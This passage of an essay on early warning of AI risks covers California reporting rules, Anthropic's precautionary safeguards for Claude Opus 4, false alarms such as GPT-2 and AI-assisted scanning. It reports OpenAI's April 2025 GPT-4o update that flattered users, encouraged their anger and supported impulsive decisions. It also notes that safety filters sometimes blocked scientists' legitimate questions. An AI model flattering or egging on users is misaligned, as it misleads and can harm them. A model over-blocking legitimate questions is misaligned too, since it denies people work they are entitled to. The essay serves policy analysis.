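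The California law goes furthest towards closing this gap. It also requires developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so they can warn officials but not outside scanners. The public gets a summary of a model's risk assessments when the company releases the model.

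Such rules can miss discoveries like the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026. A model that finds a flaw in a cipher during a test hasn't injured anyone or escaped control, so the discovery probably wouldn't count as an incident under California's definition. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government anyway. A law meant to provide early warning would require companies to report specified test results within days, and to tell officials first if publishing the results would help attackers.

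### Two warnings in spring 2025

Two cases from spring 2025 show how the form of a warning can affect the response. In September 2023 Anthropic had published a policy that required stronger safeguards for any model that could substantially help people cause a catastrophe. When the company tested Claude Opus 4, it could no longer rule out that the model gave significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It released the model on 22 May 2025 with the stronger safeguards in place, including better protection against theft of the model and filters to block dangerous answers.

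The Government Office for Science later described AI systems as having crossed critical thresholds that year. Anthropic was more cautious, saying it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold in its policy. The policy still led to action, because the company applied safeguards while it was unsure instead of waiting for proof. Nobody can tell whether those safeguards prevented an attack.

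About a month earlier, OpenAI had received a vaguer warning about an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company recalls that some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The update's results on standard tests looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of its models flattering users, but had no pre-launch test for it.

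OpenAI released the update on 25 April. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later and concluded that launching it had been "the wrong call".

The testers' unease was a weak signal in Ansoff's sense. It passed the surveillance filter, because OpenAI had asked for their opinions and recorded them. But managers trusted the favourable numbers more, and no rule required them to delay the launch. The company later said it would block launches because of such concerns even when the other results looked good.

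Two cases can't show that fixed thresholds work better than expert judgement. Anthropic was looking for a danger it had named years before, while OpenAI's testers noticed something they could not yet describe. A company needs a way to respond to both kinds of warning. A short delay and a few targeted tests would often be enough for a vague concern, which is close to what Ansoff meant by gradual commitment.

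### The cost of false alarms

Anthropic's precaution may have been a response to a false alarm, because AI gave novices no clear advantage in Active Site's laboratory trial that summer. If Opus 4 would have been no more helpful than the AI in that trial, the safeguards needlessly cost the company money and sometimes blocked scientists' legitimate questions. These drawbacks are small compared with the harm of an epidemic, and the company could relax the filters later.

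OpenAI had a similar experience earlier with GPT-2. In February 2019 it withheld the largest version because it feared misuse. By the time it released that version in November, it had found no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little direct damage, but critics had mocked the decision, and the mockery may have made later warnings easier to dismiss.

A pause or a filter is easy to reverse, so weak evidence can justify one. Replacing an organisation's encryption or cancelling a product costs much more, so it needs stronger evidence, as the break-even calculation for flagged topics implied.

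AI-assisted scanning could make false alarms a bigger problem. The World Economic Forum warns that people may lose trust in foresight if AI makes it more common but the results are poor. If a team used AI to publish 200 warnings a year instead of 20, and 14% were correct in both cases, its readers would get 172 false alarms a year instead of about 17. If they stopped reading, they would also miss the 28 correct warnings.
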